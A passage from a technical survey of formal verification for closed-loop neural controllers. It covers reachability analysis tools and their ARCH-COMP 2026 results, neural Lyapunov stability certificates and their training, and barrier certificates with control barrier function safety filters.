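*Hybrid zonotopes* store all the cases in a single object by adding factors that can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them for controllers with internal memory. It computes the set of all pairs of a first state and the state t steps later. Restricting the first state to the initial set gives the exact forward reachable set, and restricting the later state to a target gives the exact backward reachable set. To limit computation, the method can keep two-valued factors only for the neurons whose relaxation would lose the most area, and relax the rest. The proof covers a plant that is itself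 a recurrent network, so the result for a physical plant depends on how well that network approximates the real equations.

These shapes all have flat sides or are unions of flat-sided pieces, but nonlinear plants bend sets into curves. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products of factors, such as α₁²α₂. It can represent a piece of a parabola exactly, as the points (α, α²), where an ordinary zonotope would have to include the area around the curve. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so polynomial dynamics need no approximation except when the list has to be shortened. CORA uses this representation for both the controller and the plant.

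Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid still need a polynomial substitute and an error bound. The polynomial is usually a Taylor expansion around the middle of the current range. It is very accurate near the middle, but for the sigmoid σ(x/τ), centred at zero, the series converges only within πτ of zero. This distance shrinks as τ gets smaller and the sigmoid gets steeper. If the range extends beyond it, adding terms makes the error worse. Xie and Alanwar instead use a Chebyshev expansion, which fits the polynomial to the whole range at once and has no such limit.

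In closed loops with neural controllers, Chebyshev expansions give at most a moderate gain over Taylor expansions. Xie and Alanwar compared the two using polynomials of degree 4 on TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring. For smooth neural controllers, the largest initial set they could certify was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with Chebyshev expansions. The factor was 1.05 for a tanh cruise controller, and there is no gain for ReLU controllers. The difference was larger in some loops without a neural network, where the Taylor enclosure blew up after about 20 of 100 steps while the Chebyshev enclosure lasted to the end.

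Taylor models preserve correlations between state variables by writing each one as a polynomial in the same starting values. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, computes linear bounds on the network's output and substitutes them into a Taylor model of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. In its competition settings, the polynomials have order 3 or 5 in time but only order 1 in the starting state, so it handles curved sets mainly by splitting them.

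The tool immrax, from Georgia Tech, reduces the computation needed by building a larger system whose state describes the boundary of the reachable set. Simulating one trajectory of this larger system encloses all trajectories of the original. The whole computation is differentiable, so developers can use it to train a controller for robustness in the closed loop.

### Working backwards

The error in a forward analysis is usually largest at the end of the run, which is often where the goal set lies. A backward analysis starts at that end, with a target set, and computes the states that may reach the target under some disturbance, or those that must reach it under every disturbance.

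To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set, the analysis can over-approximate the may-reach set, since extra states only make the proof harder. To prove that the loop reaches the goal, the analysis must under-approximate the must-reach set, because a state included by mistake would count as a guaranteed arrival.

A network is hard to run in reverse because many inputs can give the same output. A ReLU, for example, sends every negative number to zero. In FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues therefore use the forward equations as constraints. For each state variable, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest and largest values from which the next state can lie in the target. These limits form a box that contains the may-reach set.

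The constraints need an initial range for the state, and a wide range gives loose enclosures. The method tightens them by using each box as the range for the next round. In the running example with linear bounds, suppose the target is 1 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 2 and the initial range is −10 ≤ x ≤ 10. With slope 0.5, the next state lies between 0.9x − 1 and 0.9x + 1, so x must lie between 0 and 3.33. On that smaller range neither neuron is unstable and x⁺ is exactly 0.9x, so the second round gives the exact answer, 1.11 ≤ x ≤ 2.22. On the attitude control benchmark, a rotating rigid body with six state variables, such rounds made the five-step backward set about 200 times smaller.

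The paper's most successful method for computing under-approximations guesses a set and then checks it. It samples points from the over-approximation, keeps those from which the loop certainly lands in the target, and fits the largest possible box inside their convex hull. It accepts the box only if a forward analysis verifies the whole box, so a bad guess wastes time but cannot make the result unsound.

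FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis, running forward for at least three quarters of the steps and backward for the rest. The loop reaches the goal if the forward set at the meeting point lies inside the must-reach set. It avoids the unsafe set if no forward set up to that point intersects the unsafe set and the last forward set contains no state that may still reach the unsafe set.

The combination is faster than the forward method alone on only some problems. On the unicycle benchmark, which models a simple wheeled vehicle with four state variables, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds for the largest controller. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove the reach property and 409 to prove the avoid property, or 794 in total. The total is the fair comparison because a single forward run covers both properties. On TORA, where the forward method needs only two or three seconds, FABRIC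 was several times slower. On attitude control, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster for the avoid property but slower for the reach property.

### Unrolling the loop into one graph

After each step, a step-by-step analysis discards the information about which starting state led to which current state. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, can avoid this by copying the controller and the plant once for every time step and connecting the copies into one graph. Linear bound propagation then runs backward through the entire graph and expresses a late state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. In the rotation example, the eight rotations cancel out before any set of states is enclosed in a box, so the final bound is exact.

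The nonlinear parts of the plant need linear bounds first. CLIPPER starts from lower values L(p) and upper values U(p) at the points p of a grid, chosen so that interpolating between them encloses the function everywhere. It then places one plane below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. For a lower plane with slope a, the best offset is

b = min over grid points p of [L(p) − a·p].

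Every slope gives a valid bound, so the tool can tune the slopes with gradient methods, as α-CROWN does for neurons. The tool treats a coupled term, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, as one function of two variables, which makes the computation faster. On the unicycle, bounding the cosine and the product separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long.

By default, CLIPPER advances one step at a time and stores each set as a box. If the specification fails at some step, CLIPPER computes a tighter bound for that step through the unrolled graph. The boxes from the first pass are still useful because they provide the ranges over which the linear relaxations hold.

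If the bound is still too loose, CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It can split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, or cut the set of states in two and refine the plant's enclosures on each side. It can cut the set at the start or at a later step, such as the fifteenth, and continue from each part separately. It chooses among these splits by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the final bound. With a budget of 96 pieces, allowing cuts at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

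The evaluation used discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the ARCH-COMP suite. CLIPPER solved ten of them and CORA eight. Four of the specifications are false in discrete time, and for those the paper counts a computed reachable set as a solution. Of the eight specifications that do hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. No tool solved the discrete-time quadrotor or spacecraft docking instance.

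CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also faster on the unicycle (13 seconds against 79) and on both navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to wrapping, since the sets rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER stores them as boxes. CLIPPER did better on attitude control and on a 12-variable airplane, where CORA produced no result.

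The branching never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. In the first pass over the unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable. The plant's equations caused most of the error, so refining them always had a higher estimated benefit than splitting a neuron.

### What the tools verified in 2026

The 2026 round of ARCH-COMP gives the broadest view of what closed-loop tools can do. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table lists some of Sasaki and colleagues' results, with the time in seconds for each successful proof. A dash means the tool reported no verdict.

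| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
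| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 (smaller initial set) | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The entries do not all prove the same statement. immrax assumes the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals, which changes the verdict on some benchmarks. JuliaReach models the unicycle's disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

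Finding a failure is often much easier than proving safety. The airplane has 12 state variables and six control outputs, yet three tools each took at most seven seconds to show that its controller violates the specification. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, and the airplane left the safe set within seven control periods.

Since 2025, the tools have mainly become faster, and the set of benchmarks they can decide has hardly changed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries.

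### What limits the size of a proof

The number of state variables matters most when a tool has to split the initial set. The quadrotor must climb to a given altitude and stay near it, from a starting set in which six of its 12 variables are uncertain. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour, even though it left two of the six uncertain variables unsplit. Splitting each of the six into eight intervals would have produced 262,144 pieces.

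The size of the initial set can determine whether a proof succeeds. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only when the range of each uncertain variable was reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. Covering the full set with boxes of this size would take a trillion runs of about ten seconds each.

Long runs with frequent control steps give errors more chances to accumulate. The cruise controller acts 50 times before its specification ends. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, and must hold the pole within a very small range for the last two seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high control frequency. CORA succeeded with the initial range of each of the four variables reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the initial volume.

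The shape of the specification can matter as much as the dynamics. Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and a linear plant, but no tool could prove the full specification. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Both the speed and the distance are square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the unsafe set is curved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. The margin is also very thin, since the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403. An enclosure that is slightly too large therefore touches the unsafe set almost immediately. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

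A goal is also hard to verify when the system reaches it only just in time. In simulations, the unicycle enters its goal set only at the end of the ten seconds, so the enclosure has to be precise at that moment. JuliaReach split the initial set into 21 boxes. It checked the reachable set at exactly ten seconds rather than over the whole last time interval, for which the enclosure is larger.

The training method can affect verification more than the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, both trained to steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced one. For the other, the robust controller, training used whole sets of possible states instead of single points to update the weights, which favours a controller whose output varies little over each set. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary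 controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

Network size has been a smaller obstacle on these benchmarks, but they contain no large networks. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that works from camera images. A generator network produces the image from the distance to the obstacle, and a convolutional network then chooses the braking force. The state includes only the distance and the speed. An earlier method had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe. For 1,105 of them, drag alone would stop the car in time, so the proof needs no analysis of the network. Bounding the network over several steps settled only the other 11.

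## Neural Lyapunov functions: proofs of stability

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed period, whereas a *Lyapunov function* proves convergence with no time limit. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea, which works like an energy argument, in 1892. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy, so we can tell without calculating its path that it will end up hanging still. A neural controller can add energy as well as remove it, so physical energy usually can't serve as the Lyapunov function. Researchers instead train another function, often itself a neural network, to take its place.

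### The conditions and what they prove

Place the target state at x = 0, and assume that the closed loop stays there once it arrives. In discrete time, V is a Lyapunov function if

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last condition makes V lose at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step. In continuous time, it is enough that V falls along the motion:

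∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for x ≠ 0,

where the gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable.

These conditions seldom hold everywhere, so a proof usually concerns a *sublevel set* S, the set of states in a box B around the target where V(x) < ρ for some level ρ. Suppose that every state x in S has its successor x⁺ in B and satisfies V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). Then V(x⁺) < ρ, so x⁺ is also in S. The set S is therefore invariant, and the bound holds at every later step. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it tends to zero. Since V is continuous and is zero only at the target, the state tends to the target. Every state in S therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

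The level ρ matters because a decrease in V throughout a box does not make the whole box part of the region of attraction. For example, let V = x₁² + x₂², and let B be the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0.95, 0.95) to (1.2, 0) lowers V from 1.81 to 1.44 but leaves B, and V is not known to decrease outside B.

In the running example, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. The next state is x⁺ = 0.9x, so V(x⁺) = 0.81x², and V falls by 19% at each step. This holds for every x, so the region of attraction is the entire line.

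### The trouble at the target

The same inequality is harder for a verifier to prove, because the margin vanishes at the target. The verifier must prove that V(x) − V(x⁺), which equals 0.19x², is positive. At x = 0.001 this is only 0.00000019, so almost any slack in the bounds makes the result inconclusive. Smaller boxes reduce the slack, but a box around the target always contains states with even smaller margins. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore made their verifier favour cuts through the target. In the running example, such a cut makes the bounds on the network exact.

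Many tools leave a small neighbourhood of the target unchecked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) do this in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* and note that the resulting proof does not establish convergence to the target. With some further conditions, the proof can show that the state ends up near the target.

Allowing a small tolerance weakens the theorem in a similar way. In a code example by Li and colleagues, the verifier checks that V(x⁺) is less than 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. Applied repeatedly, this inequality guarantees that V falls to about 0.00001, but not to zero. For V = x², the state would end up within about 0.003 of the target. That is close enough for most machines, but proving convergence to the target itself requires a separate argument, usually done with pencil and paper, about how the plant behaves near the target.

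### When the action has a limit

Real motors have a maximum force, and this often determines how large the region of attraction can be. Suppose that the running example can apply only actions between −0.5 and 0.5. The network still asks for −2x, so the limit takes effect when |x| exceeds 0.25. For x above 0.25, the loop becomes

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.05.

The state stays where it is if x = 1.1x − 0.05, which gives x = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the loop equation gives

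x⁺ − 0.5 = 1.1(x − 0.5),

so the distance from 0.5 grows by a tenth at every step. A state just below 0.5 moves down until the limit no longer matters, and then converges to zero. A state above 0.5 moves up without end. From x = 0.6, for instance, it enters the unsafe set beyond 1 on the 17th step. The same happens on the negative side, so the region of attraction has shrunk from the entire line to |x| < 0.5. Retraining the network cannot enlarge it, because above 0.5 even the strongest allowed action is too weak to stop the growth.

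V = x² still decreases at every nonzero state in this region, but no longer by a fixed fraction. The ratio x⁺/x is 1.1 − 0.05/x for x above 0.25, and it approaches 1 near the edge. If V must fall by at least 19% at each step, the proof works only for |x| up to 0.25. Requiring a 10% fall extends this range to 0.33, and requiring 1% extends it to 0.476. The certified region is therefore smaller than the true one, and requiring faster convergence shrinks it further.

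### Learning the controller and the certificate together

Developers usually train V and the controller at the same time. Yang and colleagues first choose a form for V that satisfies two of the three conditions whatever the weights are:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁.

Here φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive except at x = 0. The alternative is a simple quadratic function. A similar correction to the controller makes it output, at the target, exactly the action that keeps the system there.

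That leaves the decrease. At every state x in the box B, either V(x) is at least ρ, which puts x outside the region to be certified, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in B. The training loss measures how badly a state violates this:

max(0, min(ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c·H(x⁺))).

H is the distance by which the next state leaves the box, and c is a weight. The minimum appears because satisfying either alternative is enough.

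Training then alternates between two steps. The first starts from many random states and follows the gradient uphill to find states with a large violation. The second adds these counterexamples to the training data and adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss on them. This is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. The loss also needs a term that rewards a large region, because training could otherwise succeed trivially by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any states below the level ρ. Another term penalises large weights, because they make the final check harder.

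A gradient search can miss violations, so completing training does not prove stability. The proof comes from running the verifier α,β-CROWN over the whole box after training, with different values of ρ to find the largest level it can certify. If verification succeeds, the proof is valid regardless of how the training was done.

Training the controller and V together from random weights often fails because the untrained controller makes the loop unstable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear controller from classical design, then train V to fit that controller, and only then train both together.

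### From two state variables to a drone with lidar

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used an SMT solver both to find counterexamples and to give the final proof. According to Yang and colleagues, this approach produced only simple controllers and struggled beyond two state variables. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which scaled better but required a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant. In 2023, Wu and colleagues certified a cart-pole with four state variables. They also reported a result for a six-variable aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found that the verification code had skipped parts of the box of states being verified. Once the error was corrected, the training no longer worked.

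These earlier methods also required V to decrease throughout the box, but certified only the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the loss with a two-variable plant whose state shrinks by a tenth at every step, with V = x₁² + x₂² on the square from −1 to 1. The whole square is in the region of attraction, but the older methods certify only the disc inside it, which is 79% of the area. The loss can be much worse in higher dimensions. For example, an eight-dimensional ball fills only 1.6% of the box around it. The older requirement can also be impossible to meet. On a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, the gradient search always found violations somewhere in the box. Requiring a decrease only below the level ρ, and checking separately that the next state stays in the box, removed both problems.

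Yang and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the controller has access to the full state. In *output feedback*, it receives only sensor readings y = h(x). A second network, the *observer*, helps to estimate the state. It predicts the next state from the equations of motion and corrects the prediction using the difference between the latest reading and the expected one. A good controller can still fail if the estimate is wrong, so the proof must also cover the estimation errors. Adding these errors as state variables doubles the dimension.

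Their hardest case is a planar quadrotor that must hold its height using only lidar, which measures the distance to the ground along six rays. The system has eight state variables, which are the height, the tilt, their rates of change, and the estimation error in each of these four. Verification took 8.9 hours and produced the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor of this kind. They also certified a pendulum for which only the angle is measured. Its motor is limited to a third of gravity's maximum torque, so it cannot hold the pendulum still more than about 19 degrees from upright. Verification took 94 seconds.

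The proofs assume noise-free sensors and exact equations of motion. The only uncertainties are the system's initial state and the error in the first estimate.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Counterexample-guided training removes violations at individual states, but the verifier works with bounds over whole boxes of states. A controller can satisfy the Lyapunov condition at every state and still have such loose bounds that the proof takes hours. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this mismatch with CT-BaB, a method that trains on boxes instead of points. For each box, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation, and gradient descent lowers that bound.

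A single bound over the entire region of interest would be far too loose, so CT-BaB starts with a coarse grid and refines it during training. After each pass through the data, it halves every box whose bound still allows a violation, along whichever side reduces the loss most. For the lidar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 94% of them. α,β-CROWN then started from these boxes and split the difficult ones further, processing 2.7 billion smaller boxes in all.

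The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. "Check" is the time for the final proof, and "total" includes training. The last column gives the volume of the region CT-BaB certified, divided by the volume the older method certified.

| System | State variables | CEGIS check | CT-BaB check | CEGIS total | CT-BaB total | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
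| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 2.1 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min | 1.1 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min | 2.0 |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h | 164 |

On the lidar quadrotor, the final proof was more than 11 times faster than before and covered 164 times the volume. The speed depends on reusing the boxes from training. Without them, the verifier did not finish within its 12-hour limit. Training took two hours instead of seven and a half minutes, so training and proof together were about three times faster.

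The factor of 164 corresponds to a region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, because volume multiplies across eight dimensions. The certified region is also small in absolute terms. It fills about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues search, which limits the height error to 10 centimetres and the tilt error to 36 degrees. For the two-variable pendulum, the share is 88%.

The networks are also small. The controllers have eight neurons per hidden layer, and V is a quadratic function rather than a network for the cart-pole and the quadrotors. These proofs are difficult mainly because of the number of state variables and the equations of motion, as in reachability analysis.

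### Checking a ReLU certificate piece by piece

If V is a ReLU network, there is an alternative to bounding everything at once. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list all the regions on which the network is linear and check them one at a time. A linear function on a region with flat sides takes its smallest value at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners proves that it is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each region. If its value there is g, the decrease condition reduces to

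g·f(x, π(x)) < 0.

Only the plant and the controller still need bounds. Hyperlyve computes these bounds by linear bound propagation and tightens them with the inequalities that describe each region. It finds the regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. The regions that a later layer creates inside one region of an earlier layer don't depend on the earlier layer's other regions, so separate processors can work on them in parallel.

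A function made of flat pieces can have an isolated minimum only at a corner, so the target has to be at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting the constant terms in the first layer to zero. They leave out only the states within 0.000001 of the target in every variable, whereas the competing tools leave out states within distances ranging from about 0.0001 to 0.1.

Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every faulty region, so the next round of training has more counterexamples to use. On one early candidate for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model from meteorology, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

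Training and proof together took 11 seconds for a pendulum with a small neural controller, and 53 minutes for a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four 64-neuron layers. The final check of the arm took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, which had to treat the whole domain as a single problem, did not finish within an hour. The largest system, an epidemic model with ten state variables and no controller, took 77 seconds. The method requires smooth closed-loop equations, so the controllers use tanh instead of ReLU.

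Yarbrough and colleagues describe the whole domain as certified and compare it favourably with the smaller regions of attraction that other tools report. That comparison is too generous because their test shows only that V decreases throughout the domain, and a trajectory can still leave through the side, as in the square above. Unless something else keeps trajectories inside, the proof of convergence covers only a sublevel set that fits within the domain.

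### Which functions make good certificates

The form of V affects how much of the true region of attraction a proof can cover. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms on two plants with two state variables each, with training and verification taking one to six minutes in total. Their certificates are *control Lyapunov functions*, for which every state except the target has some action that lowers V. The most successful network was a PLNet, which has the form

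V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖².

The network G multiplies the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. These limits keep V between two quadratic functions, so the sublevel sets of V cannot become extremely long and thin.

On the pendulum, the PLNet certified an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarged the regions without retraining by checking successive square rings around the original domain, which raised the areas to 821 for the PLNet and 324 for the quadratic. But on the path-tracking vehicle, the quadratic had the larger area after enlargement, 56 compared with 24. More flexibility in V doesn't always give a larger region. Among PLNets on the pendulum, the tightest limits tested, with ν twice μ, gave the largest area, 1,511, compared with 232 when ν was 32 times μ.

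A more basic question is whether a neural certificate can cover the whole region of attraction. In theory, the ideal certificate is a *maximal Lyapunov function*, whose sublevel sets grow to fill the region. Networks can approximate any smooth function as closely as desired, but this alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate. The rate at which V decreases approaches zero near the equilibrium, so even a tiny approximation error there can make V increase.

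Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, gets around this by multiplying a network term by a function V₀ that is already known to work close to the target:

V(x) = V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)).

Near x = 0, the exponential is close to 1 and V behaves like V₀, so V decreases in some neighbourhood of the target whatever the weights of N are. Further out, N can change the shape of V. Liu proves that functions of this form can certify regions arbitrarily close to the full region of attraction. The theorem requires the dominant part of the dynamics near the target to be stable. This holds for every system with a stable linear approximation there. The theorem shows that suitable networks exist, but it doesn't bound their size or guarantee that training will find them.

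Liu verified two examples with two state variables, including a model of two generators on a power grid. α,β-CROWN took 20 and 53 seconds on a graphics processor, while the SMT solver dReal took 1,045 and 346 seconds. For a third example, with ten state variables, Liu only tested samples. Of a million random points, about half lay inside the proposed region, and V decreased with a clear margin at each of these. Liu presents this as numerical evidence, not proof.

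### Statistical certificates

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) try to draw a stronger conclusion from samples. In continuous time, V must have a negative rate of change throughout the region, except in a small neighbourhood of the target that needs its own proof. This condition holds if the largest rate outside that neighbourhood is negative. To estimate the largest rate, they run many noisy searches that climb towards high values, divide the results into groups and keep the maximum of each.

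Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes like record floods, describes how such maxima are distributed. Under the paper's assumptions, the distribution has a finite upper endpoint, which is the largest rate in the region. SCORE fits the distribution, calculates an upper confidence limit for that endpoint, and accepts the region if the limit is negative.

A confidence level of 99.99% means that, if the assumptions hold, the calculated limit should fall below the true maximum in only about one in 10,000 repetitions of the procedure. It is not the share of starting states that converge or the probability that the system is stable. One assumption is that the searches have explored the region thoroughly enough, which in general no finite number of samples can confirm. If V increases only in a small pocket that every search misses, the fit can look excellent and the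 certificate can still be wrong. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a *conditional statistical certificate*. A sound verifier would at worst report such a case as unknown.

In return, SCORE can handle far more state variables. It accepted a system with 500 of them within ten minutes, while the exact methods in the comparison could handle only between two and 20. But that system was linear, and the eigenvalues of a linear system's matrix show exactly whether it is stable. In the nonlinear test, which had two state variables, SCORE accepted 83% of the true region of attraction with a polynomial V from sum-of-squares programming and 37% with its own simpler choice of V. Sum-of-squares programming, an exact method, certified 95% by itself. Neither test included a neural controller, so SCORE has not been tested on the large systems for which a statistical certificate would be most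 useful.

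## Barrier certificates and control barrier functions: proofs of safety without a time limit

A *barrier certificate* proves that a system stays safe for as long as it runs. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, but many systems never settle. A delivery robot, for example, only has to keep clear of people and walls while it runs. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004, and the argument works like a proof by induction.

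### Safe at the start, and no step leads out

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x.
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x⁺) ≥ 0.

By the first condition, h is not negative at the start. By the third, if h is not negative at one step, it is not negative at the next, and so on forever. By the second, the system is therefore never in an unsafe state. The states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set that contains every initial state and no unsafe one. With a bounded disturbance, the third condition has to hold for every disturbance within the bound. (Random disturbances need a different condition, which limits the probability of failure.)

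Computer scientists prove facts about program loops in the same way, by finding an *inductive invariant*, a property that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats both methods as cases of one scheme, in which a proof rule lists the conditions and a certificate is any function that meets them.

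For the running example, take h = 1 − x² and let the system start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1. Then h is negative exactly on the unsafe states. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.9x, so h(x⁺) = 1 − 0.81x², which is positive whenever x² ≤ 1. The system therefore stays safe for all time. It also stays safe under a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, because then |x⁺| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

Unlike a reachability proof, this one takes the same amount of computation however long the system runs. But the third condition must hold at every state with h ≥ 0, including states that no trajectory reaches.

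Every safe system has a barrier certificate in principle. The function h that equals 1 on the states the system can reach and −1 on all others satisfies the three conditions. Writing down this h requires the exact reachable set, so the practical question is whether some simple function also satisfies them.

A weaker third condition lets simpler functions qualify. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses *K-inductive* certificates, which require h to be non-negative at a step only if it was non-negative at the previous K steps. In addition, h must be non-negative for the first K steps from every initial state. In the earlier example, the plant's two-variable state rotates by 45 degrees at every step. The square from −1 to 1 is not invariant, because points near its corners rotate out of it. But two steps make a quarter turn, which maps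 the square onto itself. If the state is in the square at two consecutive steps, it is also there at the next one, so the square meets the weaker condition with K = 2.

In continuous time the state cannot jump across the boundary of the set. For a smooth h, the usual condition is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

with a constant α > 0. This lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. After time t, h is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value. The discrete-time counterpart is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1, which leaves at least (1 − γ)ᵏ of the starting value after k steps.

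### Leaving the action open

So far the controller was fixed. A *control barrier function* requires only that a safe action exists in each state, and leaves the choice among safe actions to whatever controller is running. Ames and co-authors developed the idea in the 2010s, with adaptive cruise control as an early application. They considered plants that are linear in the action, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which covers most vehicles and robots. The function h is a control barrier function if every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has some allowed action u for which

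∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

In discrete time, at least one allowed input u must lead to a next state x⁺ with h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x). Agrawal and Sreenath applied a discrete-time version to walking robots in 2017.

Any controller that always chooses such an action keeps the system in the set. This leads directly to a safety filter. Let u₀ be the action that the controller proposes. The filter applies the action u that solves

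minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the condition above, with u in the allowed set.

The filter knows the current state, so h, ∇h, f and g are just numbers at that moment and the condition is a linear inequality in u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and solvers are fast enough to handle a small one at every control step. If the actions have no limits, there is even a formula. Write the condition as a·u ≥ b. When u₀ satisfies it, the filter leaves u₀ alone. Otherwise it applies

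u = u₀ + a(b − a·u₀)/‖a‖².

Now take the running example in discrete time, with h = 1 − x² and the rule h(x⁺) ≥ 0.5·h(x). Suppose the state is x = 0.9 and the controller proposes u = 1, which would give x⁺ = 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09, an unsafe state. Here h(0.9) = 0.19, so the rule demands

1 − (x⁺)² ≥ 0.095, or |x⁺| ≤ 0.951.

Since x⁺ = 0.99 + 0.1u, the action u can be at most −0.39. The filter would replace the proposed action of 1 with about −0.39, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The network's output at this state, −1.8, already satisfies the rule, so the filter would leave it unchanged.

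If the controller keeps outputting u = 1, the filter lets the state move slowly towards the boundary, to 0.951, 0.976 and then 0.988. It must apply a larger opposing force each time, but that force approaches 1 without exceeding it.

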